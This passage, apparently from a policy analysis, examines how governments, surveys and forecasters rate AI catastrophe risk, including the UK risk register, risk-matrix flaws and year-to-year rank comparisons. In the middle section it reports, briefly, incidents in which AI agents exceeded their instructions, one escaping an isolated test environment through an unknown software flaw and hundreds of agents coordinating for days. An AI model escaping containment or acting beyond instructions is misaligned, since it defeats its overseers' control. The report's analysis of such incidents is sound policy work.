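In public, ministers rely on the distinction between acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks, which the government tackles through policy. AI as a whole clearly fits the chronic description better, but a particular AI disaster may be acute. The government keeps climate change off the risk matrix as a chronic risk but gives heatwaves and floods their own entries, and it could do the same for specific AI events. So far it has included cyber attacks that AI makes easier, but not an event in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes.

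The department would then have to remove highly unlikely extremes from its scenario. It would probably cut the millions of deaths, which might leave two weeks of disruption to hospitals and payments. That scenario could still receive a high impact score, but it would no longer describe the catastrophe that worries many specialists.

Low probability alone might not exclude the original version. An older, undated guide to the classified assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives the usual minimum as a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or five times the minimum. The superforecasters were among the more sceptical forecasters, and extinction is the most extreme outcome. Still, officials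 were supposed to have evidence that a risk met the minimum, and they might not accept a forecast. The danger may also be much lower in the next few years than later in the century.

On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median forecast for a global catastrophe from AI under rapid progress was ten times as high for 2100 as for 2030, so a risk matrix that covers only five years would leave out about nine-tenths of that risk. A two-year horizon would leave out even more. It isn't obvious which horizon applies, because the event could be classed as malicious or as an accident. An AI system that deliberately evades its operators resembles an attacker, but the method for malicious risks depends on judging an attacker's intent, and people disagree about whether an AI system can have intent. If officials treated the event as an accident, they would need data on past accidents, and they have very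 little.

Under the older guide, officials could exclude a scenario because there was too little evidence or because it was too specific to assess. An AI scenario would have to be more specific than "AI goes badly wrong", which is too vague to plan for, without becoming a detailed story with no precedent. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK parliament's upper chamber, calls both the likelihood and the impact of losing control of AI uncertain.

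The last obstacle is the rule against duplication. The guide told officials to avoid several scenarios with very similar consequences, and to leave out a risk if a more likely one would do much the same harm. If an AI system shut down the electricity grid, hospitals would need the same generators as after any other national power outage, so the existing entry would cover it. This is efficient for planners, but it makes it harder to find out how the government rates AI, because an entry that doesn't mention AI may cover an AI disaster.

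The guide may be out of date in places, because it was written when the whole assessment covered two years and still included chronic risks, which officials described as increasing or decreasing over a set period. The government dropped chronic risks from the classified assessment in its 2022 review and from the public register in 2023. AI's exclusion as a chronic risk is therefore a fairly recent choice about method, and a future review could reverse it.

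### The case for these rules and the case for a separate entry

The government mainly argues that the register has to be useful to emergency responders. A fire service can rehearse for a flood, but it can't do much about a gradual loss of entry-level jobs. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, made a similar argument to a member of parliament who asked about climate tipping points. The register is for events that need an emergency response within two to five years, and officials consider longer trends when they update it.

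Officials also want a representative set of events rather than a complete list, so that they can prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. Stockpiles and trained response teams are useful whether the cause is a storm, a hostile state or an AI system. And a precise-looking number could mislead people if it has no sound basis.

These arguments are strong for the slow harms that dominate the Chronic Risks Analysis but weaker for sudden ones, as events in 2026 showed. The new edition of the register came out on 14 July. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported incidents in which AI agents went well beyond their instructions. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), as minister for AI, told parliament that one agent had used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated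 test environment, and that in another case hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days.

The minister said that all of these incidents arose in test or development environments, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented them. However, the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. Narayan concluded that there could be "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI's abilities advance faster than the means of controlling it. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

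The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published in October, goes further, warning that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Ministers are also considering whether to strengthen the law that protects essential services so that it addresses loss of control. The government is building an emergency response to AI incidents, so it evidently thinks some of them would be acute. That makes it hard to see why the register should treat AI only as a chronic risk.

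Long before this, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), urged the government to extend the assessment well beyond two years so that it could capture extreme risks. Officials have since extended it to five years for non-malicious risks, which is still too short for most forecasts of an AI catastrophe. In a September 2025 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined the UK's readiness for AI security incidents. According to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the risk of major incidents keeps growing as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used.

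The register has two good precedents for an AI entry. The first is the pandemic scenario, which involves "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has identified, so officials can evidently write a usable scenario without knowing the exact cause. They have a long record of past pandemics to guide them, though, and nothing similar for AI. The second is digital resilience failure, for which officials put the likelihood anywhere from 1% to above 25% and the impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. If they can plot an event with that much uncertainty, uncertainty alone is not a good reason to leave out a serious AI incident.

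On balance, the critics have the better argument when they call for an acute entry on AI agents that escape control. Hospitals, banks and local authorities would have a scenario to rehearse, and the public would learn roughly how likely officials think it is. The entry wouldn't show how the government rates the danger of human extinction, because officials would still have removed the extremes. That would require a different kind of assessment.

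### How other countries treat AI

A 2022 US law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilisation as a whole, and the research organisation RAND did the assessment. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It gives AI its own entry and is not limited to disasters that could happen within five years.

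RAND's team described several ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. It could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, or destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. People could also lose the power to make important decisions for themselves. The researchers didn't give a numerical probability for an AI catastrophe. They could use the physical record of past events for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but AI has no equivalent record. RAND's assessment is almost the reverse of the UK register, because it covers the worst outcomes but gives no likelihood score to compare with that of a flood or a power cut.

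Switzerland and Norway use methods closer to the UK's. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection assessed 44 hazards in its 2020 national risk analysis. Officials described each hazard at three levels of intensity and used the middle one for the risk matrix, so the matrix left out the most extreme version, as in the UK. The Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection published a set of crisis scenarios in 2019. Both countries included cyber attacks, but neither gave AI an entry.

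| Assessment | Does AI have its own entry? | Scenario | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2026 | Only as a chronic risk, off the grid | None | None | None |
| RAND for the US government, 2024 | Yes | AI worsens other hazards, destabilises society or disempowers people | No number | Up to a global catastrophe |
| Switzerland, 2020 | No | None | None | None |
| Norway, 2019 | No | None | None | None |

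The Swiss and Norwegian editions are weak evidence about official opinion today because both came out before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when few governments treated AI as an emergency-planning problem. The UK register is more informative because its officials had AI in mind and still left it off the matrix.

### How to look for AI in any register

A search for "AI" in the list of entries is only the beginning. These steps should turn up most of what a government has published:

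1. Read the introduction to see which risks the government accepts for the list. Look for a time horizon, a minimum level of harm, and any distinction between sudden events and long-running problems.
2. If AI has an entry, read the scenario before the scores. An entry about false information or a failed computer system says nothing about loss of control.
3. Look through the entries for cyber attacks, infrastructure failure, biological attacks, election interference and armed conflict, and check whether officials mention AI as a cause or as something that makes the event worse.
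4. Search for companion documents on chronic, emerging or strategic risks. Parliamentary answers are worth checking too, since they can reveal an assessment that the government hasn't published.
5. Check the publication date, and find out whether the public document leaves out anything in a classified one.

If AI is still missing after all this, a reader can conclude only that the government hasn't published a score for it. Climate change isn't on the UK grid either. An earthquake is, although officials gave both it and the failure of the water supply the lowest impact score in the 2025 edition. They moved the water supply failure to the highest score in 2026, after further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had expected.

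## Putting the judgements on one scale

A leaders' rank, a forecaster's probability and a blank space on a government's grid could all reflect the same concern about AI, or three separate ones. Two judgements express the same concern if they pass four tests:

- They are about the same harm, in kind and in size.
- They cover the same time horizon.
- They put AI in the same order relative to conventional hazards such as war and pandemics.
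- They respond in the same way to new evidence.

The engineers, the chamber of commerce and the civil protection agency would have the same concern about the old dam if they all had in mind a collapse that kills at least 1,000 people by the end of 2036, thought it more dangerous than wildfire, and became more worried after an inspector found a crack.

Checking how judgements respond to new evidence requires at least two rounds of answers, one before and one after the same news. The table applies the other three tests.

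| Source | Harm | Horizon | AI's place among conventional hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Any negative effect of AI, with no minimum | Two and ten years | Below armed conflict over two years, above it over ten |
| Allianz Commercial | Harm to a company | One year | Far above a pandemic |
| United Nations | Harm to a large part of humanity from AI and other new technologies | To 2050 | Just below weapons of mass destruction and a new pandemic |
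| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Loss of control; separately, 10 million deaths | Ten years; to 2050 | Not asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 9 | Death of over a tenth of humanity | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | About 30% of all catastrophic risk this century if progress is slow, 67% if rapid |
| 2022 forecasting tournament | Death of over a tenth of humanity | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Superforecasters: below nuclear weapons, above pathogens |
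| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or an equivalent | Five years | Not asked |
| Australian study | From about nine deaths upwards, in Australia | Five years | Not asked |
| UK government register | A national emergency | Two or five years | Not on the grid |

Only Wave 9 and the 2022 tournament match on both harm and horizon, and the same institute ran both. The next closest match is between the national security professionals and the Wave 9 experts, who both looked ahead to 2050. The professionals' median was below 5% for an AI catastrophe with 10 million deaths. The experts' median was 1% or 5%, depending on the pace of progress, for one with more than 800 million deaths. The smaller disaster should be more likely, so the professionals may well be less worried than the experts, even though the percentages look similar.

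Most other pairs of sources can't be compared, however they rank the hazards, because they cover different harms or different time horizons. We therefore can't tell from the published answers whether the respondents worry about different things. Some arithmetic can make a few of the sources more comparable.

### The 2030 forecasts on the UK grid

The median estimate among the experts in Wave 9 was a 0.08% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. On the UK grid, 0.08% falls in the lowest likelihood band, and 1% falls on the line between the second and third bands. The impact is at the top level in both cases.

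The UK has about 69 million people, so losing a tenth would mean 6.9 million deaths. Multiplying that number by each probability gives the expected deaths, the average toll over many imagined repeats of the same five years. That comes to about 5,500 deaths for slow progress and 69,000 for rapid progress.

For comparison, the 2025 edition of the register projects 840,000 deaths in its pandemic scenario, according to the *Pandemic preparedness strategy* from the UK's health department (DHSC). This assumes that half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, a fatality rate that the Cabinet Office gives in its description of the scenario. The 2026 edition puts the scenario's likelihood at 5–25%. The last row below is an invented hazard that only just reaches the top impact level.

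| Hazard | Likelihood | UK deaths if it happens | Likelihood band | Impact level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 6.9 million | 1 | 5 | 5,500 |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 6.9 million | Between 2 and 3 | 5 | 69,000 |
| Pandemic | 5–25% | 840,000 | 4 | 5 | 42,000–210,000 |
| Invented hazard | 5–25% | 1,001 | 4 | 5 | 50–250 |

If AI progress is rapid, then, the expected toll from an AI catastrophe is within the range for a pandemic. If progress is slow, it is about an eighth of the bottom of that range. Both results depend on several assumptions:

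- The UK loses the same share of its people as the world does. A distant nuclear war might spare it, while an engineered disease probably wouldn't.
- Exactly a tenth of the population dies. The forecasters' definition requires more than a tenth, so this understates the toll, and the calculation also leaves out every smaller AI disaster.
- The median forecasts are right. People are bad at judging probabilities as small as 0.08%, so the figure of 5,500 could easily be several times too high or too low.
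- The period from mid-2026 to the end of 2030 counts as five years. If officials treated the event as malicious, they would look only two years ahead, and both AI figures would fall by more than half if the risk is spread evenly.
- Officials accept the death of a tenth of the population as a reasonable worst case. They might well exclude it as too extreme.
- The pandemic's likelihood applies to the full 840,000 deaths. That toll assumes that nobody does anything to slow the disease, and it comes from the edition before the one that supplies the likelihood.

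The pandemic's position is also open to dispute. Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, reports that the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25%, one band higher than the register does. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment* also uses reasonable worst-case scenarios, but its scenario may be milder than the register's. Multiplying the agency's likelihood by the register's death toll could therefore overstate the danger.

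### How a grid can put risks in the wrong order

Because the top impact level has no ceiling, the invented hazard and the pandemic occupy the same cell, even though the pandemic's expected toll is about 840 times as high. The lowest likelihood band also does not distinguish a 0.08% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

A grid can also reverse the order of two risks. The invented hazard is three likelihood bands above the slow-progress AI catastrophe and in the same impact band, so a reader of the grid would treat it as the bigger risk. But its expected death toll is at most 250, compared with 5,500 for the AI catastrophe.

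*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 such faults and gives an example of a reversal from the work of Tony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably count as frequent, but only the one-ounce spill is negligible. The matrix therefore rates the first leak medium and the second high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second.

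Cox (2008) argues more broadly that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that the chance of a wrong ranking is even higher when likelihood falls as impact rises. In that case, a matrix can do worse than a random guess.

A small example shows how this can happen. In a grid with two rows and two columns, likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A risk is "high" if both values are above 0.5, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is. If likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75, more harmful risks are less likely. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and impact 0.15 is then medium, with an expected loss of 0.09, while a risk with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 is low, with an expected loss of 0.14. All the medium risks have an expected loss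 below 0.125, and all the low ones have at least 0.125. The grid therefore ranks every pair of medium and low risks in the wrong order, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

The general pattern is common in real lists of hazards, though they don't follow the rule so neatly. Loss of control in the Australian study is one example.

Some users make the problem worse by multiplying the two scores. Krisper objects that the scores only put the levels in order, so their product has no clear meaning. On the UK scales, each step up multiplies both the likelihood and the number of deaths by about five, so adding the scores gives a much better guide to expected deaths than multiplying them. A 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths (likelihood 1, impact 5) and a 2% chance of 100 deaths (likelihood 3, impact 3) both come to two expected deaths. Adding the scores gives 6 for both risks, but multiplying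 gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second. Multiplying therefore ranks rare, extreme risks too low, and an AI catastrophe is likely to be one of them.

Raters may bias the scores in the same direction. Krisper cites evidence that people avoid the ends of a scale, and a review summarised by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, lists "centering bias" among the known faults of matrices. An AI catastrophe under slow progress belongs at an end of both scales.

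### What grids are good for

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these faults but argue that matrices have other uses. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, finds them very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data, though inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Talbot also complains that Cox's paper relied on poor impact definitions and lacked proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would help raters agree on a cell, but 1,001 deaths and 6.9 million would still fall in the same impact level unless someone added more levels at the top.

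A matrix's design also affects how well people understand it. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) point out that most of the theoretical criticism concerns matrices with precise numbers on both axes, and that the UK's grid isn't one of these. They ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, using the register's likelihood bands and invented flood risks. A matrix was not always better than a short paragraph of text. People understood the matrix better when its labels increased in proportion to the risks (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625) instead of running from 1 to 5.

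The researchers also tried a grid whose cells get bigger towards the high-risk corner, a shape the UK adopted for its 2020 register. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from their institute, the Winton Centre, reports that people using this grid answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. They got more than a third wrong, even though the grid was supposed to make these questions easy.

The best defence of the UK grid is still that it serves emergency planning, which the UK Government wants to be "cause-agnostic". A hospital planning for mass casualties needs to know that a scenario is plausible and roughly what it would involve, but not whether the expected toll is 5,500 or 50,000.

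This defence would be stronger if officials kept to it. The UK government says in its guide to the 2026 register that its standard scales let users "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". It also lists the most significant risks on the basis of likelihood and impact. The grid is too coarse for a minister who has to divide a budget between AI and pandemics. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international standard for risk management advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, but the published cells don't contain enough information for that.

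Expected deaths aren't a perfect guide either. On that measure, a 1% chance of losing 6.9 million people counts the same as the certain loss of 69,000. A country could recover far more easily from the smaller loss, so a government might reasonably spend more to prevent the larger one.

### Why the Delphi estimate looks too high

Krisper prefers a loss exceedance curve to a matrix. The curve shows the chance that losses will exceed each possible amount. It never rises as the loss grows, because any disaster that kills a million people also kills more than 50. This makes it useful for checking whether probabilities from different sources are consistent.

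Wave 9 gives two points on such a curve for AI. The experts put the chance of the smaller AI event (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) at 62%, and a quarter of that probability, just over 15%, falls by 2031. For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030, the chance is between 0.08% and 1%.

Saeri and colleagues' threshold of 1 million deaths or $100 billion lies between the two, so the probability of reaching it should be between 1% and 15%. Their panel's mean was 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone, over about the same period. The true gap may be much larger than 6 percentage points, because the Wave 9 figure covers every kind of AI event while the Delphi figure covers only one of 24 categories.

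Part of the gap could come from comparing a median with a mean. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would greatly surpass humans within two years of roughly matching them. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19%. If the Delphi answers were skewed to the same degree, their median would be about 11%, which is below the Wave 9 figure. The mean isn't always higher, though. For a period of 30 years, the same experts' median was 75% and their mean was 62%. The Delphi answers probably include a few very high ones, like the engineers' estimates for the dam, and anyone could check this in the published data.

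Intangible harms explain less than they seem to. The Delphi scale's top level also includes a total surveillance state, a worldwide breakdown of trust and the abolition of human rights. If the chance of a catastrophe measured in deaths or money were 15%, an independent 8% chance of one of these other outcomes would raise the total to about 22%. But other top-level outcomes, such as civil wars or blackouts across several countries, would almost certainly do $100 billion of damage, so the Wave 9 event would already include them if AI caused them. Only catastrophes with too few deaths and too little financial damage to count as the Wave 9 event, such as near-total surveillance without much violence, would add to the total.

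The choice of experts can make a large difference. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and AI specialists put it at 0.35%, 35 times as high. For the smaller event in Wave 9, however, superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts. The superforecasters' 70% for 2050 implies a 17.5% chance by 2031, which is inside the Delphi estimate's 95% interval of 16.9–26.4%. So a difference between specialists and good forecasters doesn't fully explain the gap, which may have more to do with who joined the Delphi panel and with its members rating only the risks they claimed to know about.

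The two surveys also differed in what they told respondents to assume about safeguards. The Delphi estimate of 21.5% assumes no new AI-specific safeguards, and it falls to 12% with practical ones. The Wave 9 forecasters were given no such instruction for the smaller event, so they had to judge for themselves how much governments and companies would do. Someone who accepted both Delphi figures and put the chance of no new safeguards at one in three would estimate about 15%.

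Either the skewed answers or the safeguards alone could explain the gap on dangerous capabilities, but they are less likely to explain the gap across all 24 categories. If the other 23 categories added as little as 15 percentage points of separate risk, the gap would more than triple. The most likely explanation would then be that the Delphi panel was more pessimistic or put a few precautionary points in the top level.

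Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since an estimate of 21.5% would count as consistent with a forecast of 3%. The platform question they cite also uses a different threshold, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

### Can a low rank fit these probabilities?

In the World Economic Forum's survey, leaders ranked AI 30th of 33 risks over two years. A person could easily agree with that ranking and also accept the Wave 9 forecast for slow progress. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% is almost certain that none will happen in the next two years, so they could sensibly give AI a 3 out of 7.

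The same person could also rank AI much higher over a ten-year horizon. Under slow progress, the forecast rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 1% by 2050. The probability grows more than twelvefold while the period grows about fivefold, so an AI catastrophe becomes more likely relative to any hazard whose yearly chance stays the same.

With the forecast for rapid progress, how well the rankings fit depends on how the person uses the severity scale. If they rate what will probably happen, a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is still compatible with a low score. If they rate expected harm, AI belongs near a pandemic, and 30th place looks much too low. The rise to 5th place is also harder to explain. The forecast grows from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050, roughly in line with the longer period, so the fear of mass death wouldn't by itself lift AI above steadier hazards, though lost jobs or another slower harm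 might.

The Delphi estimate is the hardest to reconcile with 30th place. Spread evenly, a 21.5% chance over five years is about 9% over two. Someone who saw a 9% chance of a million deaths by 2028 would hardly put AI near the bottom of the list, but they might if they mainly expected a loss of $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, or had already counted the damage under cyber insecurity.

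## Checking whether rankings hold from year to year

A single year's ranking can't show whether AI's place in it is stable, or whether two groups respond in the same way to new evidence. Comparing several years is hard because organisers keep editing their lists and questions. If AI rises from 10th place to 2nd, respondents may have become more worried, or the organisers may have changed a label.

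The safest procedure has four steps:

1. **Match the entries.** Put each risk beside its counterpart in the earlier list, and note any that split, merged, appeared or disappeared.
2. **Check the wording.** Compare the definitions, the scale, the time horizon and the number of choices each person had.
3. **Check who answered.** Compare the size and make-up of the samples, and find out whether the same people took part twice.
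4. **Measure agreement**, but only between rounds that pass the first three checks.

### Matching the entries

The World Economic Forum's list of risks shrank from 50 in 2013 to 30 in 2017, according to *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017). The Forum dropped or merged around 20 risks and split one entry, on inflation and deflation, into two. Even a risk that kept its name is hard to track by rank, since 25th place was the middle of the list in 2013 and close to the bottom in 2017.

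AI had no entry of its own in those years. The closest entry in 2017 was "adverse consequences of technological advances", which wasn't on the 2013 list. In *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network*, Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018) matched entries across all five editions and grouped this one with earlier entries on digital misinformation and orbital debris. That grouping may be good enough for modelling how risks trigger one another, which was their purpose. It would be a poor basis for a history of worry about AI, because hardly anyone who picked orbital debris in 2013 was thinking about AI.

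Conventional hazards have the same problem. The same researchers grouped the spread of infectious diseases with an earlier entry on chronic disease. More recently, the Forum changed "interstate armed conflict" to "state-based armed conflict", a label that also fits a government fighting rebels. War ranked 5th for the two-year outlook in both the 2024 and 2026 reports, but respondents may not have been rating quite the same thing.

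### When one severity score replaced likelihood and impact

For its 2017 report, the Forum asked about likelihood and impact separately. According to the insurer Zurich, respondents rated likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic). Readers could have plotted the average ratings on a risk matrix.

The series breaks at the survey of September and October 2021, when a ranking replaced the 1–5 scale. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) explains that the change was meant to let people answer with more confidence. Each respondent chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by the damage they might do over the next ten years. The first choice earned 9 points, the second 8, and so on, so a risk that everybody considered the tenth worst would have scored nothing. The separate likelihood question was replaced by one about when each risk would become a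 critical threat, with the options of within two years, in two to five, or in five to ten.

That format lasted one year. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023*, published in January 2023, introduced the current severity question and scale. The separate scores were already gone from the January 2022 report.

The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) compares rankings from 2022 with those from later years despite this break. The severity question in the 2022 report covered only a ten-year period, so the two-year rankings for 2022 must come from the question about timing, and the ten-year rankings probably do too. Answers to that question show how many people expect a risk to become critical in a given period, not how severe they think it would be.

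### AI's place in the Forum's reports

AI has had its own entry since the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*. The table also shows the broader technology entries that preceded it.

| Report | Entry | Question | Risks on the list | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adverse consequences of technological advances | Likelihood and impact, separately | 30 | None | None |
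| 2022 | Adverse technological advances | Probably when the risk would become critical | 37 | Outside the top ten | 8th |
| 2023 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Severity, 1–7 | 32 | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |
| 2024 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Severity, 1–7 | 34 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | The same | Severity, 1–7 | 33 | Probably in the bottom third | 6th |
| 2026 | The same | Severity, 1–7 | 33 | 30th | 5th |

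AI's place on the 2025 two-year list is an inference. The World Economic Forum says the largest moves between the 2025 and 2026 two-year lists were rises of eight places and falls of seven, and it doesn't mention AI among them. If AI moved no further than that, it ranked between 23rd and 33rd in 2025.

The jump in the last column between 2023 and 2024 may reflect growing worry about AI, since respondents to the 2023 report answered in autumn 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. But the World Economic Forum also changed the entry from frontier technologies in general to AI in particular. The 2023 entry could have had a low average even if respondents already feared AI, because they may have worried little about the other technologies it covered. Frontier technologies now have a separate entry, which ranked 33rd over two years and 25th over ten in 2026.

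The three reports since then are much easier to compare, because they used the same question and a list of nearly the same length. AI moved only one place on the ten-year list, while some other risks moved much more. Crime and illicit economic activity fell 14 places on that list between 2025 and 2026, and geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to the top of the two-year list. AI's rank barely changed even though the sample grew from just over 900 people, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), to 1,302.

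This steadiness seems to contradict *How have the world's risks changed in the past 20 years* (Shine and Atkinson, 2025), which reports that views of technological risks have been among the most volatile in the survey's history. But three years is a short time, and some of the older volatility may have arisen because the Forum kept changing the entries.

### Measuring agreement with a rank correlation

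A rank correlation summarises how closely two whole rankings agree. The usual version is Spearman's, which for lists without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of risks in both lists, and *d* is the difference between a risk's two ranks. Squaring the differences makes one large move count for more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. The result is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is exactly reversed, and close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

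Between the chamber of commerce's two surveys, drought kept its rank, the river flood and the dam each fell two places, the port rose one and wildfire rose three. The squared differences (0, 4, 4, 1 and 9) add up to 18. With five hazards, ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (5 × 24) = 0.1. The first year's ranking was almost useless for predicting the second, although no hazard's average score changed by more than one point.

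A real example comes from the French insurer AXA, which surveys risk experts every year. Atlas Magazine gives their top tens for 2024 and 2025:

| Risk | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 | Order among the eight, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geopolitical instability | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI and big data | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tensions and social movements | 5 | 5 | 5 |
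| Natural resources and biodiversity | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Energy | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Financial stability | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Macroeconomics | Outside the top ten | 7 | – |
| Demographics | Outside the top ten | 10 | – |

Eight risks are in both years' lists, in the same order, so every *d* is 0 and the correlation is 1. But macroeconomics and demographics replaced the risks that had been 8th and 9th, so a fifth of the list changed.

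Top-ten lists overstate stability because the risks that moved furthest are often missing from one of the lists. The two newcomers must have ranked below the other ten in 2024, if AXA's list included them at all, and the two that left must have ranked below the other ten in 2025. Ranking all 12 this way gives a correlation between 0.83 and 0.86, depending on the order within each missing pair. That is still high but no longer perfect. The full list might give a lower or higher figure.

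A high correlation can also hide a change in the risk a reader cares about. AXA also surveys the general public, and AI and big data rose from 10th to 7th on the public's list in the same year. The correlation for the nine risks in both years' top tens is still 0.95, because nearly all the risks other than AI stayed in the same order.

Individual ranks are least reliable where average scores are close together. Suppose that 33 risks are spread evenly over two points of a seven-point scale, so that neighbours are about 0.06 apart. If 1,100 people rate each risk and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, chance alone would typically shift a risk's average by about 0.06 from one year to the next. A risk could easily move up or down a place even if nobody changed their mind. Real lists are more crowded in the middle, where a risk could move several places. AI's rise from 6th to 5th in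 the Forum's ten-year ranking is too small to interpret.

### Why AI jumped in the Allianz barometer

Allianz Commercial presents the ranks of its AI entry since 2021 (11th, 12th, 14th, 12th, 10th and 2nd) as a single history. The entry had a different name until 2026, as noted on the methods page of the full report.

Apart from AI, the barometer's rankings were steady. For the 19 risks in both the 2025 and 2026 lists, the rank correlation is 0.91, or 0.97 without AI. The squared rank differences add up to 98, and AI accounts for 64 of that total. The large change was specific to AI, and it has several possible explanations.

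A change in the sample is the easiest explanation to reject. Allianz surveyed 3,778 people for the 2025 edition and 3,338 for 2026, in the same two months of the year. The share answering for large companies fell only from 46% to 44%, and the other groups changed just as little. AI also climbed into the top three for companies of every size and in every region. No plausible change in the mix of respondents could have raised AI's share of responses from 10% to 32%.

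Allianz attributes the rise to more firms depending on AI, often before they have rules or trained staff for it. The entry had been rising since 2023, two years before it was renamed, which supports this explanation. In the 2025 edition, it already ranked 5th in the UK and 6th in the United States and Japan. The rise was probably not a reaction to large losses. In *AI Risk*, Allianz reports few confirmed AI-related losses and says that, on claims data alone, AI wouldn't yet be among the main causes of loss, though its part in many incidents is hard to prove.

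The change in wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. The old entry, "new technologies", mentioned AI only as an example, alongside connected or autonomous machines. A manager worried about legal liability or false information from AI could have overlooked that entry but would be unlikely to miss the new one. Allianz also asked in both years whether AI was bringing respondents' industries more risks or more benefits. The share who saw more risks rose only from 15% to 19%, and the share who saw more benefits fell from 50% to 44%. Opinion became more negative, but by much less than the ranking suggests.

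The voting rule can also magnify a small change. Respondents could choose up to three risks, so a manager who moved AI from fourth most important to third went from giving it no vote to giving it a full one. Respondents chose about 2.7 risks each in both years, so AI's additional votes had to come largely at the expense of other risks. Natural catastrophes fell from 29% to 21%, which Allianz Commercial attributes partly to a quiet hurricane season. If all eight of those percentage points went to AI, a stormier year could have left AI with 24% and in 5th place.

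Different time horizons explain much of the contrast between Allianz and the Forum. Allianz asks about the year ahead. The Forum's closest equivalent is its vote on the most likely crisis of 2026, in which AI entered the top ten after missing it the year before. AI therefore rose on both short-term lists that autumn. It had little room to rise on the Forum's ten-year list, where it was already 6th. The exception is AI's two-year severity rating, which stayed low.

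Adoption and wording probably both contributed to the jump, but the published results don't show how much each contributed. Allianz could have measured the effect of the wording by showing the old label to a random half of its respondents and the new label to the rest.

### Separating changed minds from changed samples

An average rating can change from one year to the next because the mix of respondents has changed, even if the wording is identical and nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 50 academics rate AI 6 out of 7 and 50 managers rate it 4, for an average of 5. The average falls to 4.6 if the next year's sample has 30 academics and 70 managers and each group gives the same rating as before. If the organisers publish results for each group, a reader can weight them by the first year's proportions and get 5 again.

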